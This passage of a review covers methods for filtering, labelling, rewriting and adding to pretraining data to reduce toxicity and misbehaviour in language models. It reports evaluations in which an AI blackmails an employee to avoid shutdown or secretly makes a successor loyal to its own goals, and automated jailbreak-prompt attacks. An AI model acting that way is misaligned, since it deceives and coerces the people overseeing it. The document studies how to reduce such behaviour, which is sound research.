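If c is a label and x is a sentence, the loss for a document of n sentences is

loss = −log p(c₁, x₁, c₂, x₂, … , cₙ, xₙ)

In the earlier "you are a" example, where the classifier flags eight of the ten insults, a model that learned the frequencies would continue with an insult 2.2 percent of the time in a "good" sentence, the same as with masking, and every time in a "bad" one. The model has therefore learned how to write abuse as well as when to avoid it. Anyone who can choose the token can make it write abuse, which is a serious drawback for a developer who publishes the model.

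The researchers compared conditional training with ordinary training and four other methods, using models with 124 million parameters trained on 3.32 billion tokens of text. They tested each method on toxic language, personal information such as email addresses, and Python code that breaks a standard style guide. They scored code line by line and other text sentence by sentence.

| Method | What it does with low-scoring text | Outcome |
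|---|---|---|
| Conditional training | Labels it "bad" and trains on it | Best overall balance of less unwanted output and general ability |
| Filtering | Deletes documents with a low average score | Large reductions, but the greatest loss of general ability on two of the three problems |
| Unlikelihood | Penalises the model for predicting it | Large reduction in toxicity, small reductions in the other two |
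| Reward-weighted regression | Gives it less weight in the loss | Small reductions and a clear loss of ability |
| Advantage-weighted regression | Gives it less weight if it scores below what the model expected | Much the same as reward-weighted regression |

When the models wrote without a prompt, conditional training cut the average toxicity score by about 92 percent, from 0.0141 to 0.0011. It also roughly matched ordinary training on general language tests. Detoxify both labelled the training sentences and scored the output, so the true drop in toxicity may be smaller.

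Conditional training and filtering also differed in how much text they judged at once. Conditional training labelled every sentence, while the filter averaged the sentence scores and judged whole documents, so it would have missed isolated abuse in long pages. The researchers found that control tokens worked substantially better on sentences than on whole documents, so some of conditional training's advantage over filtering probably comes from judging smaller pieces of text.

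To test resistance to attack, the researchers had another language model write prompts meant to provoke bad output and improve them over ten rounds. The model with control tokens was up to ten times less toxic than the ordinary one, though the unlikelihood model did even better. The prompts were still getting more effective against every model in the last round.

Labelling worked better when it started early. For personal information, the score for unwanted output was 0.0013 with labels throughout training, 0.0018 with labels in the second half only, and 0.0023 with labels in roughly the last tenth.

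Google used control tokens in PaLM 2, a large model from 2023. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* reports that Google labelled only a fraction of the pretraining data and still got good results for toxicity. Arnett and colleagues add that the labels came from a fixed version of Perspective.

If Perspective assigns the labels, the model still learns from harmless text in African American English that Perspective scores as toxic, but it learns to write such text after the wrong label. In DeepMind's sample of tweets, Perspective flagged 27.9 percent of those in this dialect and 15.4 percent of those in white-aligned English. At those rates, asking the model for "good" text would make the dialect about 15 percent rarer relative to white-aligned English. That is a much smaller loss than deletion can cause, but it would affect everything the model writes in normal use.

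Labelling suits a company that runs its own model and wants it to recognise abuse, because the company can set the label token to "good" and stop users from changing it.

### Rewriting the web for SafeLM

*Safety Pretraining* combines labelling, rewriting and added text to train SafeLM, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters. The researchers first scored web pages from 0 to 5, giving each page the highest score that any of its content deserved.

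| Score | Examples of content | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing unsafe | Keep unchanged |
| 1 to 3 | Mild swearing, minor insults, stereotypes, moderate violence | Rewrite as educational text |
| 4 to 5 | Slurs, threats, extremist beliefs, instructions for crimes | Turn into refusals and moral lessons |

The scale covers much more than toxicity. A brief mention of someone's political or religious beliefs is enough for a score of 2, and so is mild medical advice without a disclaimer. The researchers scored each page with both a language model and a small classifier and used the higher score, which catches more harm but causes more false alarms. As a result, the pipeline probably rewrites many pages that a toxicity filter would keep.

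The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 rewrote the pages in formats such as a podcast, a textbook chapter or a conversation between a parent and child. Most of the prompts specify an audience of middle school students. They require the model to keep the core ideas, explain why anything sensitive is sensitive, and make every sentence safe to read on its own. The rewriting produced more than 100 billion tokens, which the paper calls recontextualised text.

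For pages that scored 4 or 5, a model wrote dialogues in which one person makes a harmful request and the other politely declines and explains why. Llama then turned these dialogues into articles with a moral lesson, like those on an educational website.

The researchers also inserted a special token, a harmfulness tag, at random points in unsafe passages until the tags made up 5 percent of the text. The model learns to predict the tag near harmful content. As the model writes, a search procedure compares several possible continuations, discards the half most likely to lead to a tag, and picks the most probable of the rest. Unlike the "good" token, which instructs the model, the tag lets the search use the model's own predictions as a warning of harm.

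### How much each step helped

The main test measured attack success, the share of harmful requests that a model complies with. All the models had the same kind of post-training, including safety examples, and they rarely complied at first. The researchers then fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems, because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. The table shows attack success after this fine-tuning and two measures of ability. Each row after the second adds something to the row above it.

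| Training data | Attack success | Average on nine benchmarks | TriviaQA (factual questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 38.8% | 42.8% | 35.2% |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% | 34.6% |
| Plus rewritten pages | 33.6% | 43.5% | 33.0% |
| Plus refusals | 25.1% | – | – |
| Plus moral lessons | 20.0% | 42.9% | 33.3% |
| Plus harmfulness tags | 8.4% | – | – |

Filtering alone made the model less safe. The researchers think this happened because a model that has never seen unsafe patterns doesn't learn how to respond to them. The result fits the 4chan experiment, which found that some exposure to harmful text can help post-training.

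The table doesn't show whether deletion contributed to the final result, because no model was trained on the unfiltered text plus the refusals and lessons. How much each addition helped may also depend on the order in which they were added. Moral lessons lowered attack success by 5.1 points when added after the refusals, and might have lowered it more if added first.

The tags had a large effect, but only when the model learned them in pretraining. When the researchers introduced them during fine-tuning instead, attack success after the mathematics training was about 30 percent.

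A model can also get a low attack success rate by refusing too much. The paper's introduction mentions a modest effect of this kind, but when the researchers gave each model 300 harmless requests that sound harmful, the safety-trained model was at least as helpful as the ordinary one. A test of that size could easily miss a change of a few percentage points.

### What a rewrite loses

The paper's main example of rewriting starts from a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. According to the caption, the picture shows three Black victims, one on the ground and two still hanging, and Americans often bought such postcards as souvenirs. The rest of the page is website clutter, such as an invitation to post a comment.

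In the rewritten version, a child asks about an old postcard of people hanging from trees. The parent explains that these were lynchings, a painful part of the country's history connected to racism and a lack of respect for "people who are different from us".

The rewrite keeps the subject and adds a moral judgement that the caption lacks. But the published part of the dialogue omits the city, the year, the number of victims and the fact that they were Black. It also omits the souvenirs, which are perhaps the most revealing detail on the page because they show how openly people celebrated these murders. The unpublished part may include some of these details.

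The rewrite also introduces problems. It mentions trees, which the original does not, but the mob hanged the men from a lamp post. The phrase "different from us" implies that the parent and child are not Black. A model trained on many such dialogues could learn to treat white readers as the default, although a classifier would not flag any single sentence as harmful.

The original caption also accurately describes an atrocity without endorsing it, so the scorer should not have flagged it if the aim is to remove abuse. Rewriting the caption does less damage than deleting it, but leaving it alone would have been better.

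The benchmark results don't show that rewriting recovered lost facts either. When the researchers added the rewritten pages, accuracy fell slightly on TriviaQA and rose from 27.1 to 28.7 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. Both changes are small enough to be noise, and guessing on MMLU would score 25 percent.

Rewriting makes most sense for text whose information is useful but whose wording isn't, such as a rant that contains a correct explanation of how a law works. It works poorly for statutes, court opinions and historical documents, because their exact wording is part of the information.

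### Rewriting hate speech

*Detoxification for LLM* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents HSPD, a method intended to stay closer to the original text. HSPD pairs a 3-billion-parameter model, which rewrites each text, with a smaller one trained on hate speech. When the smaller model gives a possible next token a much higher probability than the larger one does, HSPD makes that token less likely in the rewrite. The method regenerates the whole text, although the abstract describes it as rewriting toxic spans.

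HSPD produces 18 versions of each text and keeps the one with the highest score:

score = ½ × (1 − toxicity) + ½ × similarity

Detoxify supplies the toxicity score. Similarity compares embeddings of the original and the rewrite, with 1 as the highest value.

To test the method, Shao and colleagues fine-tuned existing models on 640 rewritten texts and had them continue statements from ToxiGen. The original GPT2-XL, an older model with about 1.5 billion parameters, produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries for 54 percent of prompts. Fine-tuning on the rewrites reduced this to 18 percent. (The fall from 0.42 to 0.18 in the paper's abstract is a comparison with the best rival methods.) For prompts about disability, which the rewritten texts did not cover, the rate fell from 40 to 19 percent.

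The model's writing became much more repetitive: its measure of distinct word pairs fell from 0.43 to 0.22. Accuracy on MMLU fell by only one point. Detoxify helped choose the rewrites and also scored the output, so the scores favour the method. Fine-tuning on 640 short texts is also weak evidence about pretraining on a rewritten corpus, where the model would learn facts as well as tone from the rewrites.

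Shao and colleagues measured lost meaning numerically only by embedding similarity, which averaged about 0.87 in one set of experiments. They acknowledge that they lack a systematic human evaluation, and their examples show why one is needed. An insult aimed at foreigners became a statement that foreigners "just don't bother me", which is nearly the opposite. A threat to stab a Muslim family became a wish to "intervene harshly".

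In a more worrying example, HSPD rewrote a claim that Jews are in charge, originally expressed with a slur, as "the Jews have taken control". The scoring formula encourages this because removing the slur lowers the toxicity score, while keeping the conspiracy theory preserves similarity to the original. Most filters would easily catch the original, but the rewrite resembles the polite prejudice in ToxiGen that Perspective mostly missed. Rewriting hate speech while preserving its meaning can therefore make a corpus look cleaner without removing the prejudice.

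If a text consists only of a hateful claim, deleting or labelling it is usually better than rewriting it, because a rewrite would either preserve the claim or invent something the writer never said.

### Adding warnings to historical text

Public-domain text is much scarcer than web text, so developers who use it have more reason to avoid deletion. Arnett and colleagues therefore propose adding a warning to moderately harmful text and rewriting only the worst. They choose the treatment by adding up a passage's scores from their classifier, Celadon, which gives up to 3 points in each of five categories.

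- Passages with a total of 3 or less stay unchanged, unless they score 3 in a single category.
- Passages with a total of 4 to 6, or with a 3 in one category and 0 in the rest, get a content warning.
- Passages with a total of 7 or more go to Llama 3.1 for rewriting.

Llama writes each warning in the language of the passage and explains why the passage may be harmful on cultural, ethical, legal or moral grounds. It isn't given Celadon's scores, so it can contradict them by writing that the passage is harmless. The warning stays in the corpus either way. The warning is similar to a control token, except that the model trained on it also learns a reason.

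A text needs a total of 7 points to be rewritten, and since no category can contribute more than 3, it must contain harm in at least three categories. A newspaper editorial that openly promotes racial hatred and calls for violence, but has no other bias, scores at most 6 and gets only a warning. Adding a mildly sexist remark could send it for rewriting. A rule based on the highest category score would match the severity of the harm better.

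Keeping the editorial with a warning may still be right for a historical corpus, because it preserves evidence of what people wrote. Adding a warning to the Duluth caption would also preserve its place and date. But Arnett and colleagues do not report training a language model on the treated text, so the effect of the warnings on a model is unknown.

### Adding text about well-behaved AI

Deletion, labelling and rewriting all require a developer to find the text that causes harm, which is hard when each document is harmless on its own. A newspaper article about the risks of AI is not toxic, and neither is a novel about a murderous computer. But a model trained on many such texts may learn that AI systems usually misbehave, and so misbehave itself when someone calls it an AI assistant.

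*Alignment Pretraining* tested this with 4,174 questions in which an AI must choose between an acceptable action and a harmful but tempting one. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can secretly make the new system loyal to its own goals. Filtering out most discussion of AI cut harmful choices from 45 to 31 percent. This supports the idea that ordinary writing about AI affects a model's behaviour, though the filter also removed neutral and positive text.

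Adding text worked much better. The researchers used several language models to write research papers, news articles, stories and other documents in which an AI faces such a choice, acts well and explains why it rejected the alternative. These documents made up about 1 percent of the training tokens, and nothing else in the corpus changed. The share of harmful choices fell from 45 to 9 percent. Filtering the corpus as well made little further difference.

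The documents covered the same situations as many of the test questions, so the model might have just learned the answers. To check this, the researchers tested it on 1,503 questions that were not used to write the documents. On these, the added documents cut harmful choices from 40 to 6 percent, compared with 22 percent for filtering. This is good evidence of a broader effect, although the same model wrote all the questions in the same two-choice format.

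The difference persisted after post-training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on the extra documents made the harmful choice 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model.

A developer can use this method without restarting training. When the researchers added the documents only in a final stage, about the last 1 percent of training, the post-trained model made harmful choices 15.2 percent of the time. The rate was 13.2 percent when they added documents throughout training, which took about ten times as much added text. Average performance on seven ability tests fell by two points with late additions and four with additions throughout.

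These tests measure what a small model says an AI would do in a situation described in a paragraph. They don't show how a capable model would act with real tools, or whether adding examples of polite conversation would reduce toxic language.

### Documents that explain values

Anthropic has tested a similar approach on larger models that can use tools. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used fictional scenarios in which a model can do something unethical to reach a goal. In one, the model learns from company emails that an employee plans to shut it down and is having an affair, and it could use the affair to blackmail him.

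Kutasov and colleagues trained models on stories about AI systems that act well and on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Their best mixture lowered the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, even though the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers.

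Documents also taught the constitution's content better than the same information written as questions and answers. Kutasov and colleagues suggest this is because models already learn facts from documents, while chat examples mostly teach them how to use what they have learned.

They also compared training on examples of good behaviour with and without good reasons. They first collected about 10,000 examples of a model facing a temptation similar to those in the tests and, as a filter would, kept only those in which it behaved well. Training on these lowered the average rate of misconduct in three scenarios only from 22 to 15 percent. Training on examples the model wrote when prompted to reason about its values lowered the rate to about 3 percent.

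The most efficient dataset contained advice to people with ethical dilemmas. Training on 3 million tokens of it reduced misconduct to about 1 percent, the same result as training on 85 million tokens of examples that closely resembled the tests. The model trained on the advice also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour.

These experiments trained existing models further and did not build a new pretraining corpus. Kutasov and colleagues also point out that their tests can't rule out misconduct in other situations, and that the method doesn't replace good rewards in reinforcement learning. The results do suggest that added stories should include the reasoning behind an AI's good behaviour as well as the behaviour itself, because the reasoning is probably the most useful part.

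### Does the writing model pass on its own faults?

A language model used to rewrite a corpus can introduce its own mistakes and opinions, as Anwar and colleagues warned. People who build a filter can also impose their values by deleting text they dislike, but filtering can't add false sentences to the corpus.

In the earlier example of a million documents, deletion at the low threshold would remove 99,400 harmless documents along with 5,700 toxic ones. Rewriting would keep some version of them all, but if it distorted 5 percent, it would add about 5,300 inaccurate documents to the corpus. These could do more damage than the same number of random errors, because a single model tends to repeat the same mistake.

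Such errors get into real datasets. One violent passage in Arnett and colleagues' data stops partway and is followed by a language model's refusal to continue. Another example, supposedly from old public-domain newspapers, describes a terrorist who recruits on social media. A language model probably wrote it, perhaps while correcting scanning errors. Llama labelled one passage as discriminating against non-Mormons partly because the passage called them "Gentile".

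*Safety Pretraining* found similar problems when choosing a model to score its pages. Llama models often gave harmless text a 4 or 5. One gave a 4 to an article about robotic sunglasses because of a joke about the sun's radiation. The researchers used a different model for the final scores but still used Llama for the rewriting. If Llama also overestimates harm when rewriting, it may add warnings where none are needed.

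Hidden traits are harder to find. Gisler and colleagues showed that a model's paraphrases can pass on its preference for an animal even when the text is unrelated to that animal. But this transfer is much weaker between unrelated models, so using a rewriting model from a different family than the new model should reduce the risk. The new model can still learn opinions and habits that are visible in the text.

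Kutasov and colleagues' results are the best evidence that a flawed model can still write useful training data. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of the test scenarios, but training on the advice dataset it wrote reduced the rate to about 1 percent. Claude had compared each answer in the dataset with the relevant part of the constitution and rewritten it. Without that step, the rate was 19 percent. The model was evidently better at applying a written standard than at behaving well by default.

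The constitution's values are still Anthropic's view of how an AI should behave, not neutral ones, and a model trained this way is supposed to adopt them. But because the constitution is public, outsiders can read it and object to particular parts. Objecting to the values in 100 billion tokens of rewritten web pages would be much harder, because many of the judgements come from the rewriting model and nobody wrote them down.

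A developer who rewrites text should keep the originals and have people compare a random sample of them with the rewrites. The readers should look for missing names, dates and numbers, invented details, changes in what the writer endorses, and prejudice that survives in politer words. As in the audit of missed harm, a clean sample doesn't rule out errors. Even if readers find no serious distortion in 300 pairs, nearly 100,000 of ten million rewritten pages could still be seriously distorted.

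## What finer filtering requires in labels, computing and accountability

Masking, labelling and rewriting all require deciding which passages are harmful. A toxicity score is too crude for this, because a threat and a news report quoting it can get the same score. A developer who wants to treat them differently needs more detailed labels and an affordable way to apply them to trillions of tokens. The labels also reflect opinions about what a model should learn, so people outside the company have good reason to ask what they contain.

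### What a value label records

A value label should describe a passage well enough for a developer to decide what to do with it. The table shows how this could work for four invented passages.

| Passage | Type of harm | Speaker's stance | Use or mention | Target | Audience | Possible treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal attack in a motorcycle repair thread | Insult | Endorses | Use | Another member | Forum members | Mask |
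| Slur quoted in a court report | Racial abuse | Neutral | Mention | The plaintiff | General public | Keep |
| Polite article calling an ethnic group unintelligent | Prejudice | Endorses | Use | The group | General public | Mask or mark as harmful |
| Rebuttal that repeats the article's claim | Prejudice | Opposes | Mention | The group | General public | Keep |

Labels need separate entries for stance and for use or mention, because someone can mention a slur and still endorse it, as when a reader writes that a quoted slur was "spot on". The audience also matters, because a description of how people hide an eating disorder is useful in a guide for doctors but dangerous in a forum for teenagers trying to lose weight.

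Labellers also need an "unclear" option, for example when a page doesn't show whether a slur is abusive or reclaimed. If the form forces a choice, they have to guess, and those guesses look the same in the data as confident labels.

### Labelling a sample with a strong model

A developer can have a large model label a sample and then train a small classifier on those labels, as with HarmFormer and Celadon. Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter (2025) used this method in *FinerWeb-10BT* to remove menus, copyright notices and other low-quality lines from web pages while keeping the rest of each page.

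1. GPT-4o mini read 20,000 documents in batches of up to 15 consecutive lines. It marked each line as clean or wrote a short label for what was wrong with it.
2. It invented 547 labels. The researchers discarded those that it had used only once or that mostly described good text, and a second model helped them sort the other 382 into eight categories.
3. They trained DeBERTa, a classifier with about 0.2 billion parameters, on most of the 328,472 labelled lines. It then scored a sample of 10 billion tokens.

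Small models trained on the cleaned text took about a third less time to match the best score of a model trained on the original text. The test measured common sense. The researchers had not yet compared their method with deleting lines at random.

The precedent is less encouraging for filtering harmful text. Only 0.74 percent of the lines were offensive, and the classifier was worst at separating this category from the others. Two people checked GPT-4o mini's labels on 726 lines and mostly agreed with them (kappa was 0.79 and 0.60). But they saw the model's label before giving their own, which tends to raise agreement. A sample of that size would also contain only about five offensive lines. GPT-4o mini also labelled mild phrases such as "shut up" as toxic.

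A more basic problem is that GPT-4o mini received each line with its neighbours, while the small classifier received only the line itself. If the large model correctly labels a line as a quotation because the line above introduces it, the small classifier can't learn to use that cue. A classifier for value labels should therefore take the surrounding lines as input too.

Detailed labels also need many more examples. The sample contained 2,433 offensive lines. If a tenth of them were quotations, the classifier would have about 240 examples of offensive mention, and far fewer for any one target or audience. Classifiers can do badly on rare categories. When *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) rechecked 975 documents that a safety classifier had rated as severely harmful, only 2.7 percent were severe and 61 percent were benign. Typical false alarms included source code, domain registration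 records and chemical safety data sheets.

### Automated editing

A small model can also decide what to edit. In *UltraX*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a large model clean up sample pages, and a program converted the differences between the old and new versions into editing commands. They then trained a small model to write such commands for new pages. The commands can keep or delete a whole page, delete a range of lines, replace a phrase or insert a line, and ordinary software applies them.

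Writing "delete lines 14 to 15" takes much less computation than writing out the whole page again. It also leaves a record of every change, which would make mistakes like those in the rewritten hate speech much easier to find. A version for filtering harm could add commands to mask a range of lines or attach a value label to it, but Zhao and colleagues designed their method to improve quality and did not test such a version.

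They trained models with about one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of FineWeb. The average score on ten ability tests was 45.08 with the original text, 45.22 when the editor could only keep or delete whole pages, and 46.14 when it could use all its commands. Adding only line edits to the whole-page decisions gave 45.35, while adding only phrase replacement gave 44.91, which is worse than no editing. The total gain was only about one point, and most of it came from using line edits and phrase replacement together.

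The editor changed 62 percent of FineWeb's pages and deleted another 3 percent. A large model judged 80,000 of the results and gave 0.38 percent a low score. That is a good result, but at that rate about 110,000 of the 29.2 million pages in the experiment would be badly edited.

### The cost of scoring every token

Scoring a token takes about two arithmetic operations per classifier parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training takes about six per model parameter, because the model must also work out how to adjust each parameter, which takes roughly twice as much computation as making the prediction. The added cost of scoring is therefore

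added cost = (2 × C × tokens scored) / (6 × N × tokens trained on)

where C is the number of parameters in the classifier and N the number in the model. If the developer scores each token once and trains on it once, this simplifies to C / 3N.

| Scorer | Added to training a 1.8-billion-parameter model | Added to training a 100-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier with 0.2 billion parameters | 4% | 0.07% |
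| Judge with 7 billion parameters | 130% | 2.3% |

These figures assume that the scorer gives its answer without writing out any reasoning, and that scoring and training use the hardware equally well. They exclude the extra computation that long passages need and the resources needed to create the labels.

If the classifier reads 15 lines to judge one and then moves down a line, it reads everything 15 times, and the added computing rises from 4 percent to 56 percent. Labeling all 15 lines in one pass avoids this repetition. The editor released with *UltraX* has 0.6 billion parameters. Using it to read the training text once would add about 20 percent to the computing needed to train a one-billion-parameter model, not counting the computing needed to write its commands.

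The order of the filters also affects how much compute they need. Reflection AI started with 111 trillion tokens of English web text for Beam and had 9.7 trillion left after removing duplicates and low-quality text. Beam uses 23.4 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 23.8 trillion tokens in all. By the formula, a 7-billion-parameter judge would add about 47 percent to the training compute if it scored the web text at the start, but only 4 percent if it scored what was left at the end.

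A developer can also score everything with the small classifier and send only the most suspicious 5 percent to the judge. This would add about 10 percent for the 1.8-billion-parameter model and 0.2 percent for the 100-billion-parameter one. But polite prejudice that the small classifier missed would never reach the judge.

Computing is a real obstacle for a university lab but a minor one for a company training a very large model. The human time is harder to reduce. An audit in which two people each spend two minutes on each of 10,000 documents takes about 670 hours, and the developer has to repeat it for every language.

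### Whose judgement counts

Even settings that look technical involve value judgments. The F1 score, for example, gives a missed document the same weight as a false alarm. Glarou and Jaggi calculated that the threshold with the best F1 score would have left 15 percent of the medical documents in their corpus. They considered this too many and instead deleted the highest-scoring documents until they had removed 20 percent of all tokens.

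The usual way to settle disagreement between labellers is a majority vote, which can overrule every labeller from the group a text is about. Suppose a tenth of the labellers belong to that group, all of them find a phrase demeaning, and a fifth of the other labellers agree. Only 28 percent of all labellers vote "harmful", so the filter keeps the phrase. Now suppose the group has reclaimed a word, and none of its labellers object to it but 60 percent of the others do. Then 54 percent of all labellers vote "harmful", so the filter removes the word.

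Diaconescu, Slănină and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Global Norm*, argue that such differences reflect people's identities and experiences and are not just noise. They tried to adapt a chatbot to individual users by estimating each user's sensitivity to six kinds of toxicity, such as insults and threats:

sensitivity = sum of (dislike × toxicity score) / sum of dislike

The sums cover the replies a user has rated, and dislike ranges from 0 for a perfect rating to 1 for the worst. The researchers tested seven ways of adjusting the chatbot's replies without retraining it. All seven brought the toxicity of the replies 28 to 47 percent closer to that of the replies users preferred. But the method with the largest improvement mostly made the replies milder for everyone, and one method made the match worse for mixed-race users.

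The sensitivity estimates are weak, as Diaconescu and colleagues acknowledge. The toxicity scores come from Perspective and carry its biases, and a user who dislikes a rude reply because it is factually wrong will look sensitive to rudeness. The experiment still points to a practical advantage of finer treatments. A company can adjust a finished chatbot for different users, but it can't easily restore text that the base model never read. This is a reason to delete only text that nearly everyone rejects, and to label or mask disputed text.

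For disputed passages, a developer should store all the votes and note which labellers belong to the group concerned. The developer still has to decide how much weight to give that group's view, and reasonable people will disagree about that too.

### Could a censor use the same tools?

Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* that methods for removing harmful text work equally well for removing political dissent. They cite a 2024 *Financial Times* report that Chinese AI companies filter "problematic" information out of their training data and compile lists of banned keywords. They also mention an officially approved training corpus developed by the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper.

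Their argument applies especially to value labels. A keyword filter can remove pages about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, but it also removes the government's own account. A filter that records stance and target can delete criticism of the party and keep the praise. *Deep Ignorance* found that filtering out dangerous knowledge has durable effects, and that durability would be just as useful to a government that wanted to keep knowledge of a massacre out of a model.

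Ball and Hackemann want alignment research to continue, because unaligned systems can do serious harm. They call for more transparency, competition between models, and public tests for suppressed information. They also discuss the objection that they exaggerate the risk, since a government can ban foreign models and democracies have laws against some kinds of manipulation. The objection has some merit for whole topics, which a censor can already remove with crude tools, but it is weaker for viewpoints, where better classifiers would help a censor considerably.

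Defenders of filtering can reply that leaving data unfiltered is also a choice. Ball and Hackemann's own evidence supports this. Western models give censored answers to prompts in simplified Chinese because state censorship has shaped the text available in that form. A developer who leaves that text alone passes on the censor's decisions, and one who leaves web text alone passes on its abuse and its shortage of African American English.

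This reply shows that no corpus is neutral, but it doesn't justify any particular filter. The web reflects the decisions of many people and some governments, while a filter applies one company's decisions to all of its model's training data. A company with that much influence should at least publish its filtering rules.

### A model that filters for its successor

*If It's Nice, Do It Twice* (Young, 2026) proposes filtering training data repeatedly. A developer trains a model on a corpus, has it score every document against a written set of principles, deletes the documents that score badly, and trains the next model on the rest. The developer repeats this until a model gives none of its own training documents a bad score. Meta reportedly did something similar once, when it used Llama 2 to help filter the data for Llama 3.

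Young proves that the process must end, since each round can only delete documents and the corpus is finite. This guarantees little, because the process could end by deleting every document. A model's acceptance of its corpus also doesn't show that the corpus is good, because a model that fails to detect polite prejudice will accept a corpus full of it.

The more interesting claim is that harmful text shrinks rapidly even if the filter never improves. If each round removes a share p of the harmful text that is left, the share remaining after n rounds is

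(1 − p)ⁿ

The formula assumes that the filter can catch anything eventually. Suppose 60 percent of the harmful text is open abuse and the rest is polite prejudice that the filter never catches. If each round removes 80 percent of the remaining open abuse, the first round removes 48 percent of all the harmful text. From that result, the formula predicts that 4 percent will remain after five rounds, but the true figure is 40 percent. Young accepts that later rounds may remove less and replies that two rounds would still be better than one.

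If each round of filtering wrongly removes 2 percent of the remaining harmless text in one dialect and 10 percent in another, five rounds remove about 10 percent and 41 percent. These losses build up only if the models classify some documents differently from one round to the next, since a filter that classified every document the same way each time would remove nothing more after the first round.

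Young suggests that a model trained on clean text would recognise abuse because it looks unfamiliar. But a dialect that earlier rounds of filtering had mostly removed would look unfamiliar too, so the next model might remove even more of it. Young calls this an open problem and reports no experiments. Filtering may also make a model a worse judge, since the most heavily filtered models in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* were the worst at identifying toxicity.

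Young also gives a lower limit on how much useful text survives:

share of useful text kept ≥ 1 − (share of harmful text removed × dual-use documents / useful documents)

Dual-use documents are both harmful and useful. The limit, as Young states it, can't hold for every corpus, because a filter that deletes everything removes all the harm and keeps nothing useful. It holds if the filter never deletes a harmless document, which no real filter achieves, and removes dual-use documents no faster than other harmful ones.

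The proposal does have one clear benefit, a record of how several models scored the same document. People could read the documents on which the models disagreed to find where the written principles are vague. A safer version would have each new model score the original corpus instead of the previous model's selection, so that wrongly deleted documents could return. The developer should also test every model on the same set of human-labelled documents and stop if the models' judgement gets worse.

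### What developers disclose

Reflection AI's report on Beam describes its quality filters in detail, giving the number of tokens before and after each stage and showing that the model judging quality closely matched human labels (kappa was 0.82). It covers harm filtering in one paragraph, which says that automated filters removed personal information and sexual or otherwise "not safe for work" content. That paragraph gives no definition, threshold or share of text removed, and it leaves "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" for the future. Trade secrecy is an unconvincing explanation for the difference in detail, because the quality filters are probably worth more to a competitor.

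Removal counts are useful because they let readers check a paper's arithmetic. *FLUX* reports how many tokens each filter removed. Its table gives 0.26 percent as the share removed by the list of banned domains, but the counts there (16.8 million out of 424.9 billion tokens) come to about 0.004 percent. The percentage may use a different total.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), companies have to name their main public datasets and the websites that supplied the most text, and describe how they dealt with illegal content. They don't have to reveal the exact mix of sources or precisely how they curated the data. Most insults and much prejudice are legal, so a summary can meet these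 requirements while revealing almost nothing about a toxicity filter.

Enforcement began on August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In January, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries. By early December, AIAL's public tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80, along with 46 models that seemed to need a summary but had none. The tracker gives the open model Apertus an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gets a C+ and a D+, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 gets a C and a D+. These grades assess only the summaries and don't measure how well anyone filtered the data.

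What an outsider can check depends on what the developer releases.

| Question | What an outsider needs |
|---|---|
| Which large websites supplied the text? | The EU summary |
| How does the developer define harm? | The labelling instructions and thresholds |
| How much did each filter remove? | Counts of documents and tokens for each stage |
| How much harmful text is left? | The finished corpus, or a random sample of it |
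| Whose harmless text did the filter remove? | The text from before filtering as well |
| Did filtering make the model safer? | A matching model trained without the filter |

No one can answer these questions from a downloadable model alone. Users can test whether the model writes abuse or does badly on a dialect, but they can't tell whether the original web text, the filter or post-training caused the problem.

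Developers could easily publish some of the missing evidence, including the labelling instructions, the thresholds and the removal rates for each language and topic. The deleted text is harder to release because it may contain illegal material or personal information. Developers could let independent auditors read a random sample of it under confidentiality rules and publish the error rates, provided the auditors choose the sample.
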